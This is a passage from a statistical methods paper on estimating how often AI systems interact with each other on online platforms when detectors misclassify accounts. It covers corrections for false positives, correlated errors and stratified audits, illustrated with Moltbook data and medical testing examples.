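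If the errors are independent and uniform, a positive r* guarantees that the true rate also exceeds chance, with r at least as large as r*. There is no such guarantee if the errors are uneven or correlated within pairs. Calculating the excess separately for each language, genre or forum removes the part caused by differences in error rates between them, but not the part caused by errors that two parties share for other reasons, such as quoting the same text.

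The premise about chance fails most easily, because random mixing assumes that everyone could have met everyone. Newman's example is the 2000 season of American college football, in which assortativity by conference was 0.586. It was that high because the schedule mostly paired teams from the same regional conference, not because teams preferred those opponents. Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, makes the general point that people form ties through shared events, groups and activities, each of which is an opportunity to meet.

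AI systems can share such settings without choosing each other. Suppose they appear only in cryptocurrency forums, which hold a tenth of a platform's interactions, and that they are 20% of endpoints there and mix at random. Across the platform they are 2% of endpoints, but the AI–AI rate is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, ten times the q² expected under random mixing across the whole platform, and r is 0.18.

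A feed that shows everyone the same posts has a similar effect. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) studied the first three and a half days of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and treated every account as AI. One community held 68% of the posts, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. Holtz describes much of the activity as agents reacting in parallel to the same visible posts. If agents like these joined a platform that also had people on it, their comments would be concentrated on the posts the feed showed them. If the feed favoured posts by AI systems, its ranking rules would produce a large AI–AI excess.

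Operators are another source. A company that installs both a coding agent and an AI reviewer makes the two interact on every change to its programs, though neither system selected the other. Copied messages may also reflect operators more than agents. Holtz found that 34% of messages on Moltbook were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16% of all messages, but he could not tell whether the repeated text came from coordinated posting or from models stuck in a loop.

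Researchers can allow for opportunity by computing the expected rate within each forum, thread or hour and then adding the results. In the cryptocurrency example, this would remove the excess. But if AI systems went to those forums because other AI systems were there, comparing only within forums would hide the preference the researcher was looking for.

Suppose that an excess survives all this. It still does not show who did the choosing. With two types and a fixed q, the AI–AI excess and the human–human excess are always equal:

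e_AA − q² = e_HH − (1 − q)²

In the running example with r = 0.3, both are 5,880 per million. Assortativity is therefore exactly the same whether people avoid AI systems or AI systems avoid people. Knowing who started each interaction would help, since an excess of replies to other AI systems among the replies that AI systems write at least results from their own behavior.

Even then, an agent may be responding to something correlated with being an AI, such as reply speed. Half of the Moltbook posts that received comments got their first within 24 seconds. An agent that answers the earliest reply it receives would mostly answer other agents, even if it couldn't recognise them. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show agents identical messages and randomly vary the sender's stated type and the delay.

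Assortativity can also be zero when group membership affects whom people prefer to link with. Karimi and Oliveira give an example, which they call misleading, in which the minority's tendency to link within its own group is 0.8, the majority's is 0.2, and assortativity is zero. In their model, members of both groups favour the minority by four to one, so zero correctly reflects the lack of a general preference for one's own group but misses the shared preference for the minority. Similarly, if people and AI systems both came to prefer AI partners, perhaps because these always reply, AI–AI contact would grow and r could stay at zero.

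### Triangles, threads and reciprocity

To study the structure of the AI network, researchers usually keep only the accounts that the detector flags and the links between them, where a link joins two accounts that have interacted. This leaves out the AI systems that the detector missed and includes the people it wrongly flagged.

A triangle is a set of three accounts that have all interacted with one another, and researchers use triangles to look for close-knit groups. An AI-only triangle is counted as such only if the detector flags all three accounts, which has probability s³ if errors are independent, or 73% for s = 0.90. False triangles are a greater problem when AI is rare. If types mix at random, the share of triangles with three flags is m³, or 301 per million in the running example, against a true figure of eight per million. The overcount rises from 3.35-fold for endpoints to 11-fold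 for pairs and 38-fold for triangles, and only about 2% of the triangles counted as AI-only actually are.

Transitivity, the share of cases in which two accounts linked to the same third account are also linked to each other, is less sensitive to missed AIs. A closed triangle and an open chain of three accounts both survive with probability s³, so their ratio stays the same on average. Smith and Moody (2013), in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, likewise found little bias in transitivity when they removed accounts at random from 12 real networks, even when many were missing. *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations*, however, reports that random sampling severely underestimated transitivity. The studies may disagree partly because they measured closure differently, since the number of triangles per remaining account, unlike transitivity, falls by a factor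 of s².

For conversations, results depend heavily on whether the detector labels messages or accounts. If it labels each message separately, with independent errors, it flags every message in a ten-turn AI-only thread with probability s¹⁰, which is 35% for s = 0.90. The other 65% of such threads look as if a person had joined in. Even in an AI-only thread of thousands of messages, unbroken runs of flagged messages average only 1/(1 − s), or ten. If the detector labels accounts and two AI systems take turns, it classifies the whole thread as AI-only with probability s², or 81%. But it also classifies one in 400 threads between two people as AI-only, however long they are, whereas separate message labels would practically never produce this error in a long thread.

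A looser rule for message labels, requiring at least eight flags out of ten, gives a better tradeoff. It keeps 93% of AI-only threads and wrongly admits about one in 1,400 threads in which a person and an AI alternate, and almost none between two people. All of these figures hold only if errors are independent across messages. If one person's habits or a quoted passage affects every message in a thread, requiring more flags helps much less.

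Missed messages could therefore make AI conversation look shallower than it is. Holtz also found shallow threads on Moltbook, but missed messages cannot explain that result because he did not use a detector. No comment was more than five levels below the original post, and the average depth was 1.07. Reddit threads commonly reach ten or more levels when a conversation develops.

Reciprocity is the share of directed links that the other party returns. When a detector misses an AI, it removes that account's outgoing and incoming links together, so on average the share is unchanged. False positives do change it, because they add links involving people, who return links at a different rate. Holtz measured a reciprocity of 0.197 on Moltbook and cites rates of 30% to 70% for some human networks. Suppose that AI systems return 20% of links to each other, people return 50%, and 30% of mixed links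 are returned. If flagged links are divided as in the running example under random mixing, with 7% AI–AI, 39% mixed and 53% human–human, the measured reciprocity is 0.40, twice the true value.

Labelling single messages also lets missed AIs lower the measured reciprocity. If a link and its return are identified from four different messages, the detector may find the link and miss the return. A true reciprocity of 0.20 would then be measured as 0.16, even with no false positives.

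### Hubs and centrality

Centrality measures rank accounts by their importance in a network. The simplest, degree, is the number of accounts an account is linked to. Betweenness is higher for accounts that lie on the shortest routes between other accounts, while eigenvector centrality and the closely related Bonacich centrality are higher for accounts with important neighbours. For all these measures, the detector's average error rate matters less than which accounts it misclassifies.

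If an AI hub interacts with 1,000 other AI systems that have no other AI contacts, a detector with s = 0.90 finds 810 of the 1,000 links on average. But any single study would find either about 900 links or none, because the detector has a 90% chance of flagging the hub and misses every link if it doesn't.

Wrongly flagging a popular person adds a false hub to the measured network. In the running example, someone with 20,000 contacts on a randomly mixed platform would have 1,340 flagged partners, while an AI system with 1,000 contacts, 300 of them AI, would have about 305. The person would appear far more central than the AI system in a network meant to contain only AI systems. Moltbook's structure suggests that hubs could matter a great deal in real AI networks. Holtz found a correlation of −0.21 between the numbers of links at the two ends of a connection, so busy agents tend to interact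 with agents that have few links.

Several groups have simulated errors of this kind, mostly by removing accounts or links, so their results bear more directly on missed AIs than on false positives. In Smith and Moody's test on 12 networks, betweenness and Bonacich centralisation (how far a network centres on a few accounts) were sensitive to missing accounts, while closeness (based on an account's distance from all others) and the number of incoming links were robust. *Network sampling coverage II* (Smith, Moody and Morgan, 2017) varied how likely central accounts were to go missing and found that losing them caused more bias, especially in Bonacich centrality.

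Wang (2012), in *Measurement error in network data*, simulated a wider range of errors in an online social network and a citation network: missing and false accounts, missing and false links, single accounts split into several, and several merged into one. Measures were generally less robust where a few accounts held most of the links. Splitting corresponds to one operator running many accounts. A detector might label these accounts correctly, but a researcher would still count them as many independent AI systems. Platig, Ott and Girvan (2013) modelled only false and missing links. Each such error affects one link, whereas a wrong label on an account affects all of its links.

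Link errors that depend on group membership can shift rankings even when every label is correct. Stamm, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks*, found that deleting links uniformly at random did not change how well a minority was represented among the most connected accounts, but deleting them unevenly did. The journal version, by Neuhäuser et al. (2021), describes ten networks for each setting, each with 10,000 accounts and a 10% minority. Where the groups mostly linked to each other, the minority was over-represented in the top 100. Deleting links between groups reduced this over-representation, and deleting links within groups increased it. Where accounts mostly linked within their own group, the minority was under-represented whichever links the researchers deleted, except at very high deletion rates.

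Studies of AI interaction can easily delete links unevenly. Many detectors need a minimum length of text, so researchers discard short messages. If people write shorter replies than AI systems do, this removes more human–human links than AI–AI ones. Discarding a whole forum because the detector cannot handle its language removes many links at once. Kossinets simulated a comparable loss in a network of 16,726 physicists linked by co-authorship. Omitting papers at random made the network look more clustered than it was, while non-response by individual authors made it look less clustered.

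*Influence of measurement errors on networks* proposes estimating the effect of a suspected error in a particular dataset by applying the same kind of error again, such as deleting 10% of links, to the network already measured. The resulting change is an estimate of the original error's effect. In tests on random and real networks, this often worked for 10% losses, and for degree it still worked at 30%. The effect on eigenvector centrality was harder to estimate in small or sparse networks.

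The method is for missing accounts and links, and it would not work well for wrong labels when AI is rare. In the running example, the detector's errors lower assortativity from a true 0.3 to a measured 0.068, a loss of more than three quarters. Applying the same error rates again, to the detector's own labels, lowers it to 0.032, a loss of about half. The second loss is smaller because false positives in the first round already raised the apparent AI share from 2% to 6.7%, and the same error rates lower assortativity less when the group is larger. A researcher who scaled 0.068 up by the second loss would get 0.14, less than half of the true value.

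## Correcting the count with known error rates

If a researcher knows the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, and errors are independent within pairs, the true rates can be calculated from the measured ones. For single endpoints this takes one step. Since m = f + J·q,

q = (m − f)/J

In the running example, the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02, the true AI share. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for use in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. Researchers now also use it when one language model grades another's answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

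Correcting the pair counts requires three equations because the detector can flag both parties, one, or neither. The table shows how pairs of each true type are split among these outcomes when s = 0.90 and f = 0.05.

| | True AI–AI | True mixed | True human–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | s² = 0.81 | s·f = 0.045 | f² = 0.0025 |
| One flagged | 2s(1 − s) = 0.18 | s(1 − f) + f(1 − s) = 0.86 | 2f(1 − f) = 0.095 |
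| Neither flagged | (1 − s)² = 0.01 | (1 − s)(1 − f) = 0.095 | (1 − f)² = 0.9025 |

In their 2018 paper, Berry and colleagues treat these nine numbers as a matrix M. Multiplying M by the true shares gives the measured shares, so multiplying the inverse of M by the measured shares gives back the true ones. The top row of the inverse yields the AI–AI rate:

e_AA = [(1 − f)²·(both flagged) − f(1 − f)·(one flagged) + f²·(neither flagged)]/J²

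Per million interactions, the running example has 4,489 with two flags, 125,022 with one and 870,489 with none. The three terms sum to 5,607 − 8,219 + 3,012 = 400, the true number of AI–AI interactions. The other two rows recover the 39,200 mixed and 960,400 human–human interactions. Because 400 is a small difference between much larger numbers, a small percentage error in any of them causes a large percentage error in the result.

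### A shortcut

The same result follows without a matrix. Score each label 1 if the detector flags the party and 0 if not, then subtract f. The adjusted label averages f − f = 0 for humans and s − f = J for AI systems. Now multiply the two adjusted labels in each interaction. If the errors are independent, the product averages J² for AI–AI interactions and zero for the rest, because at least one factor averages zero. Over all interactions, it therefore averages J²·e_AA. Multiplying out the product gives t_AA − 2f·m + f², so

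e_AA = (t_AA − 2f·m + f²)/J²

For the running example this is (0.004489 − 0.0067 + 0.0025)/0.7225 = 0.0004.

The derivation does not assume random mixing. On the platform with a true assortativity of 0.3, the detector counted 8,737 pairs per million, and the formula corrects this to the true 6,280. On the platform where AI systems interacted only with people, the formula reduces the count of 4,200 false pairs to zero.

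If the two ends have different detectors, or one detector has different error rates for the two roles, each label needs its own adjustment:

e_AA = (t_AA − f₂·m₁ − f₁·m₂ + f₁·f₂)/(J₁·J₂)

In code review, for example, end 1 could be the author and end 2 the reviewer. If neither label had any false positives, the formula would reduce to t_AA/(s₁·s₂). With hypothetical sensitivities of 50% for authors and 98% for reviewers, the true rate would be about twice the measured one. A weak detector at either end makes the correction unreliable because it divides by J₁·J₂, which is then close to zero.

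The two-label correction goes back to Barron, who published it in 1977 for tables that compare an exposure with a disease when both are recorded with errors. His table has four cells because an exposed healthy person differs from an unexposed sick one, but a table of interactions needs only three when the order of the parties does not matter. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Greenland and Kleinbaum later extended the method to differential errors and to matched pairs. Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2013), in *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data*, point out that Barron's version assumes the errors are non-differential and independent.

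### What the correction costs in precision

Suppose two platforms have the same AI share, but AI–AI interactions are one percentage point more common on the second. The second must then have two points fewer mixed interactions and one point more human–human ones. The detector's errors shrink all three differences, multiplying them by J². The correction divides by J² to undo this, which also magnifies random sampling error.

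The matrix M has eigenvalues 1, J and J². An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular pattern, and the pattern just described has the smallest, J². The variance of a corrected pair rate therefore grows roughly as 1/J⁴, while the variance of a corrected single-label share grows as 1/J².

| Error rate for both types | J | Variance factor, single labels | Variance factor, pairs (approximate) |
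|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 39 |

The appendix to the 2018 paper mistakenly gives 0.6 as the squared determinant of the single-label matrix at a 20% error rate. In fact, 0.6 is the determinant itself, which equals J. The variance factor the appendix then calculates, 2.78, is correct. Its variance formula for pairs also leaves out the covariances between the three measured shares, which cannot vary independently because they sum to 1. If interactions are sampled independently, this omission has little effect in the running example. With 20% error rates, a 20% minority and random mixing, the formula understates the variance by about 17%.

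These factors compare the corrected and uncorrected estimates from the same detector. The loss of precision relative to a perfect detector is much larger when AI is rare, because most of the random variation comes from false pairs. In the running example, the corrected rate has 19 times the variance that a perfect detector would give. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the true rate would take about 755,000 independent interactions, compared with 40,000 for a perfect detector. Since the same accounts appear repeatedly in real data, the researcher should resample accounts and repeat the whole correction for each resample.

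Berry and colleagues tested the correction on simulated networks of 10,000 people with an average of eight links each. A 20% minority strongly preferred its own members, with a true score of 0.42 on Coleman's homophily index. The researchers sampled people by following links at random and gave the correction the exact error rates.

With a 20% error rate and a sample of 3,000, the uncorrected index was too low by 0.35 on average, an error equal to 83% of the true value. The average of the corrected estimates was off by only 0.005, but single estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, so they would typically fall between about 0.16 and 0.69. Still, nearly all were closer to the truth than the best uncorrected estimates. Unlike the uncorrected estimates, they also improved with a larger sample.

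At a 30% error rate, the uncorrected estimate of the share of links within the minority was biased, but the corrected estimate had so much random variation that its total error was larger. Correction still improved the estimate of homophily, though less than at lower error rates. The researchers conclude that correction gives reasonable results when the classifier correctly identifies more than 80% of each group.

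That threshold would be too lenient when AI endpoints are rare. If the detector's error rates were 20%, 2% of endpoints were AI and endpoints mixed at random, the corrected AI–AI rate from 3,000 independent interactions would have a standard error of about 0.0085, or 21 times the true rate of 0.0004.

### A small mistake in the false positive rate

The shortcut can also be written as

e_AA = q̂² + (t_AA − m²)/J², where q̂ = (m − f)/J

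The first term is the AI–AI rate that random mixing would produce at the corrected AI share, q̂. The second is the corrected excess over chance. A wrong value of f mainly affects the first term, and correlated errors affect the second.

In the running example, m exceeds f by only 0.017. If the researcher takes f to be 0.055 when it is really 0.05, the difference falls to 0.012. Because the correction squares this difference, the corrected rate falls by about half, from 0.0004 to 0.0002. If the researcher takes f to be 0.045, the corrected rate rises to 0.00066. An error of 0.005 in s changes the corrected rate by only about 1%.

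Few detector tests measure f this precisely. If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 human texts, a 95% interval for f runs from about 3.7% to 6.3%. Over that range, the corrected count varies from about 18 to 1,250 pairs per million. Estimating f to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 human texts from different people.

Rogan and Gladen also gave a variance formula that includes this uncertainty, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out for current users. For the corrected AI share it is

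variance of q̂ = [m(1 − m)/n + q²·s(1 − s)/n_AI + (1 − q)²·f(1 − f)/n_H]/J²

Here n is the number of endpoints in the study, and n_AI and n_H are the numbers of AI and human texts in the detector test. Collecting more interactions shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 test texts of each kind, the running example's corrected AI share of 2% would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points even with unlimited interactions. Uncertainty about f contributes over a thousand times as much to this variance as uncertainty about s, so any extra test texts should be human.

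A precise value of f or s is still wrong if it comes from different material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with language models that graded answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on one model's answers could reverse which model appeared better and produce an interval that excluded the true value. In simulations where the error rates differed enough, this correction gave worse results than no correction.

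Correcting the rate for pairs means dividing by J², which squares any proportional error in J. If an AI detector's J were about four times as large for one kind of agent as for another, and f were the same for both, using the smaller J where the larger one applied would inflate the AI–AI rate about 16-fold.

### Correlated errors survive the correction

With ρ = 0.2 between two humans, the detector in the running example measures an AI–AI rate of 0.0136. The correction assumes independence and returns

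(0.013613 − 0.0067 + 0.0025)/0.7225 = 0.0130

This is 33 times the true rate, compared with 34 times before correction.

The researcher would see no sign of error in the corrected figures. The AI share is exactly right at 2%, because ρ does not affect single labels, and no share is negative. But the corrected results imply that 65% of AI systems' contacts are with other AI systems, when the true figure is 2%. True assortativity is zero, but the estimate rises from 0.15 before correction to 0.64 after it. The correction scales up the excess of double flags as if it were real homophily that the detector had partly hidden.

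When error rates differ between communities, the corrected count can be less accurate than the raw one. In the earlier example, f was 0.41 in a community with a tenth of human interactions and 0.01 elsewhere, and the measured rate was 46 times the true one. Correcting it with the average f of 0.05 gives 0.0195, or 49 times the true rate, which would mean that AI systems interacted almost exclusively with one another. Correcting each community with its own f and then combining the results gives the true rate.

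Tang and colleagues found a similar failure in medical data. They studied 916 women who had taken both a cheap test and a more accurate one for each of two infections, bacterial vaginosis and trichomoniasis. The cheap tests overstated the odds ratio between the infections by nearly 50%. They then used the accurate results for a random quarter of the women to estimate the error rates and correct the rest. A correction that assumed non-differential, independent errors left the odds ratio almost unchanged. Only a model that allowed both differential and dependent errors came close to the result from the accurate tests.

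If ρ between two humans is known, and errors in the other pair types are independent, it can be included in the formula. Writing c for ρ·f·(1 − f),

e_AA = [t_AA − 2f·m + f² − c·(1 − 2q̂)]/(J² + c)

With ρ = 0.2, the correction returns the true rate of 0.0004. Assuming ρ = 0.19 instead gives 0.0010, and assuming 0.21 gives a negative rate. Estimating ρ requires labelled pairs, and an error of 0.01 in that estimate shifts the corrected rate by about 600 pairs per million, which is more than the true rate of 400 per million.

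### Negative estimates

The correction can produce negative rates. For single labels, this happens whenever the measured share is smaller than the assumed false positive rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four language models recommended films missing from a catalogue, and used one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the titles. Three of the four corrected rates were negative. The checker's error rate on missing films was based on only three examples, so the correction subtracted more errors than the checker had made.

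The corrected AI–AI rate can be negative by chance even when the error rates are correct. For samples of 10,000 independent interactions from the running example, its standard error is 0.00087, about twice the true value, and it would be negative roughly a third of the time.

Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. Its classifier labels each pair of comments as a whole, so the single-label correction is enough. The researchers estimated a false positive rate of 3.2% from three mistakes in 94 dissimilar pairs, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below that. Their intervals resample whole papers and allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Allowing for that uncertainty is important because three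 mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

Replacing negative estimates with zero avoids impossible rates but biases the average upwards, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged. In repeated samples of 10,000 from the running example, the average would be about 0.00058 instead of 0.0004. Researchers combining estimates from several forums or months should keep the negative values until after they combine them.

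In a large sample, a clearly negative estimate means an assumption is wrong. Edwards and colleagues recommend excluding combinations of s and f that could not have produced the measured share. For pairs, this check must include the corrected AI share as well as the AI–AI rate. If a researcher assumes f = 0.07 in the running example, the AI share is −0.4%, which is impossible, but the AI–AI rate is still a possible 13 per million because squaring the share removes the negative sign.

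### Ranges instead of a single answer

When s and f are uncertain, a researcher can report the lowest and highest corrected rates over a plausible range for each. If s is between 0.85 and 0.95, f is between 0.04 and 0.055, and errors are independent, the running example's measured rates imply between 180 and 1,110 AI–AI pairs per million. This interval contains every rate that the assumptions and the measured rates allow, but it gives no most likely value and does not account for sampling error.

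The ranges should be for s and f, not for the share of unflagged parties that are really AI. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, explains why for COVID-19. An earlier analysis had assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. This assumption implied a high infection rate, because the upper bound on infections could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. A test's accuracy can be assessed separately from how common the disease is, although Stoye notes that it may vary with the people tested.

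If s and f are measured against the same imperfect reference, such as annotators who make mistakes, some combinations of values within their ranges may be impossible. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that ignoring this makes the bounds on prevalence needlessly wide.

Ranges can also account for unknown dependence between errors. *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) gives a general method that treats the error probabilities as coefficients in a system of linear equations. For pairs, these are the nine entries of M. Suppose s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 are known exactly, but nothing is known about how errors are related within pairs. The detector could then flag both people as AI in anywhere from 0% to 5% of human–human interactions. At one extreme, all 4,489 counted pairs per million are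 false. At the other, all are real and the detector has missed a fifth of the AI–AI pairs, so the true number is 5,611. Ruling out zero AI-to-AI interactions therefore requires some limit on the dependence, even when s and f are known exactly.

The sensitivity grid below shows which assumptions matter. It gives the corrected number of AI–AI pairs per million for the running example's measured rates, with s fixed at 0.90 and errors correlated only when both parties are human.

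| Assumed f | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,809 | 1,456 | 1,104 |
| 4% | 986 | 499 | 12 |
| 4.5% | 662 | 104 | negative |
| 5% | 400 | negative | negative |
| 5.5% | 202 | negative | negative |

The possible answers run from 12 to 1,809. The negative cells help rule out some combinations of f and ρ. If the researcher is confident that f is at least 5%, and the sample is large, then ρ between two humans must be below 0.01. If earlier tests of the detector suggest a ρ of 0.02, f must be about 4% or less.

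Unlike a grid, which treats every combination of values equally, a Bayesian model gives more weight to the more plausible ones. The researcher describes each unknown quantity by a probability distribution, and the model then calculates which values are most consistent with the data. If a detector flagged 50 of 1,000 human texts, for example, the distribution for f would be centred near 5% and give little weight to 3% or 7%. Rates below 0 or above 1 have zero probability from the start, so the estimated AI–AI rate cannot be negative.

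Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) compared a Bayesian model with the Rogan–Gladen correction on nearly a million simulated datasets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. The two gave similar point estimates, but the traditional 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The Bayesian intervals and those from a newer non-Bayesian method by Lang and Reiczigel performed as intended. The simulated tests had the same error rates in the validation study and the main study, which is a favourable case.

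When the false positive rate is uncertain, so is the corrected count, as a dispute about COVID-19 showed. In April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 1.5% were positive. The test had given three false positives among 371 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.8%. With so few samples, the real rate could have been above 2%, enough to explain every positive result. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) calculated intervals for the infection rate by several methods, and all but one included zero. The Stanford team later added results for 2,953 more negative samples, which lowered the estimated false positive rate to 0.5%.

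But those samples came from several sources, and the test might have performed differently in each. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) let the error rates vary between laboratories, which gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% for the infection rate, compared with the team's 0.7% to 1.8%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, develop this into a hierarchical model, which uses the variation between past tests to estimate how much the error rates might differ in a new setting. An AI detector tested on several collections of human text could be modeled the same way, with each collection treated as a laboratory.

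For pairs, the model also needs a distribution for ρ, and that choice may largely determine the result. There are five unknowns (q, e_AA, s, f and ρ) but only two measured quantities, m and t_AA, so many combinations of the unknowns fit the measured rates equally well. Once the dataset is large, more interactions therefore barely narrow the interval for e_AA. A researcher who has only single-text tests should show how the interval changes under several distributions for ρ, including one that allows values as high as 0.1 or 0.2.

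## Correcting the count by checking a sample of interactions

A researcher can avoid estimating s, f and ρ by finding out the true types of both parties in a random sample of interactions. If 4 of 10,000 sampled interactions are AI–AI, the estimated rate is 0.0004. This estimate doesn't use the detector, so the detector's errors can't bias it, however strongly they are correlated within pairs.

The sample has to consist of interactions, with both accounts in each one labelled. If the researcher instead labels a random 5% of accounts, only about 0.25% of interactions will have both accounts labelled.

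Random labelling requires many labels when AI–AI interactions are rare. In the running example (s = 0.90, f = 0.05, q = 0.02, random mixing), 1,000 random interactions contain 0.4 AI–AI pairs on average. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the true rate takes 40,000 labelled interactions. A researcher with fewer labels has to get more information from each one, either by fitting a model to them or by choosing more carefully which interactions to label.

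### Predicting the pair instead of the party

Berry and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, recommend training a model on labelled pairs to predict the type of the pair directly. The researcher applies it to every interaction and averages the predictions. Let e_ij be the true label of a pair (1 if both parties belong to the group, otherwise 0) minus the model's prediction, and let d_i be the number of partners that party i has. Their homophily measure averages over the members of the group, so each pair has weight 1/d_i, and the estimate is unbiased if

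the expected sum of e_ij/d_i over all pairs is zero.

An ordinary linear regression meets this condition if the researcher fits it to a random sample of pairs and includes 1/d_i among the predictors, because its residuals are then uncorrelated with 1/d_i and average zero. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or has the wrong functional form. Estimating the share of all interactions that are AI–AI involves no weights, so the residuals only have to average zero.

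Multiplying separate predictions for the two parties offers no such guarantee, because the product contains the residual terms described earlier. To measure the effect, Berry and colleagues simulated networks of 4,000 people, 70% of them in the group under study. One observed characteristic predicted membership correctly about 86% of the time. Each new person formed five links, favouring popular people and members of their own group. The researchers labelled 500 people, fitted several models, estimated homophily, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

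The person-level model, which predicted each person's group separately, understated homophily by about 7.5%, even when it included 1/d_i. The ego–alter model understated it by about 2.5%, and the pair-level model had no average bias. The two biased models were almost equally accurate, with the person-level model classifying 85.9% of people correctly and the best ego–alter model 86.7%.

The ego–alter model predicts one party's type separately for each of its partners, using what is known about both parties. It might give the same account a 60% probability of being an AI in an exchange where replies take two seconds, and 20% in one where they take an hour. For each interaction, the researcher multiplies the two parties' predicted probabilities. The model's main advantage is that training requires the true type of only one party per pair. If 30% of account holders answer when asked what they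 are, both parties will have answered in only about 9% of interactions.

Some bias remains because the residuals at the two ends can still be correlated. Even so, when homophily was weak, the ego–alter model had a lower overall error than the pair-level model, whose predictions were noisy. The pair-level model did better as homophily increased, and Berry and colleagues recommend it wherever researchers can label both ends. For those who can't avoid person-level predictions, they suggest holding back some labelled pairs and calculating the residual terms on them.

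All the models were unbiased in a variant where people chose partners by the observed characteristic rather than by group. The AI equivalent would be a platform where agents meet only because they post in the same forums, and where the forum is an input to the model. If agents meet because of something that isn't an input, single-party predictions will capture only part of the homophily.

These results come from a group that made up most of the network. At a prevalence of 2%, 500 random endpoints include about ten AI systems, too few to fit any of the three models well. The researcher first needs a way to find the rare pairs.

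### An audit of one million interactions

The detector can help with the sampling even if its labels are poor. The researcher groups the interactions by whether the detector flagged both parties, one or neither, labels a random sample from each group, and scales each sample's results up to the size of its group. The next table shows the results for the running example with 500 labels per group.

| Flags | Interactions | True AI–AI pairs | Expected AI–AI pairs among 500 labels | Each pair found adds | Standard error |
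|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4,489 | 324 | 36 | 9 | 52 |
| One | 125,022 | 72 | 0.29 | 250 | 134 |
| None | 870,489 | 4 | 0.002 | 1,741 | 83 |

The sample from the first group gives a good estimate of its 324 AI–AI pairs. The other two groups together contain only 76 such pairs but contribute most of the uncertainty. About three times in four, the researcher will find none in the samples from those groups and will report a total near 324. Finding one among the sampled interactions with a single flag raises the estimate to about 574, and finding one among those with no flags raises it to about 2,065. These estimates average to the true 400, but hardly any single audit would come close to it.

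The standard error of the total is 166, compared with 516 for 1,500 labels spread at random over all interactions. The lower figure is misleading, because the usual formula calculates it from the pairs found and gives zero for any group where none were found. Finding no AI–AI pairs among 500 labels is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to about 0.6%. That share would mean up to 750 hidden pairs in the group with one flag and up to 5,200 in the group with none. Reducing the limit of 5,200 to below 100 would take about 26,000 labels in that group, all negative.

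The audit remains valid when errors are correlated. If the detector's errors on two humans are correlated at ρ = 0.2, the first group grows to 13,613 interactions and the matrix correction gives a rate 33 times too high. The audit still estimates 324 real pairs in that group, with a standard error of 93. Correlated misses are harder to handle. If the detector always missed both AI systems or neither, 40 pairs would be in the group with no flags, where a small sample would almost never find them.

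For a fixed number of labels, the standard error is lowest when each group's share is proportional to N·√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is the fraction of it that is AI–AI. With 1,500 labels, the three groups get 289, 747 and 464, so about half of the labels go to interactions with one flag. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 166 to 156. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports simulations in which such an allocation helps when the variance differs between groups.

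The formula can also be risky because p has to be estimated from a pilot sample. If the pilot finds no AI–AI pairs in a group, the estimated p is zero and the group receives no labels. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) guards against a similar problem by mixing the calculated sampling probabilities with equal ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30, so that every item has a meaningful chance of selection.

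Detector scores can make the search more efficient. Suppose the unflagged party scores just below the threshold in 10,000 of the interactions with one flag, and these 10,000 contain 50 of the group's 72 real pairs. Splitting the 500 labels evenly between these interactions and the rest of the group lowers the group's standard error from 134 to 110.

The researcher can instead label only interactions with two flags and estimate the number of missed pairs from s. Labelling removes the false pairs whatever the values of f and ρ. A labelled sample of 500 gives an estimate of about 324 real pairs, which is a lower bound on the total apart from sampling error. If misses are independent, dividing by s² = 0.81 gives an estimated total of 400, with a standard error of about 64.

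Even without assuming independence, the estimated total stays within a narrow range. A detector that flags 90% of AI endpoints in AI–AI interactions must flag both parties in 80% to 90% of those interactions, so 324 confirmed pairs imply a total between 360 and 405. If s is between 0.85 and 0.95, the range is 341 to 463. For the same uncertainty about s, the matrix correction gave 180 to 1,110, and it also required limits on f and independence.

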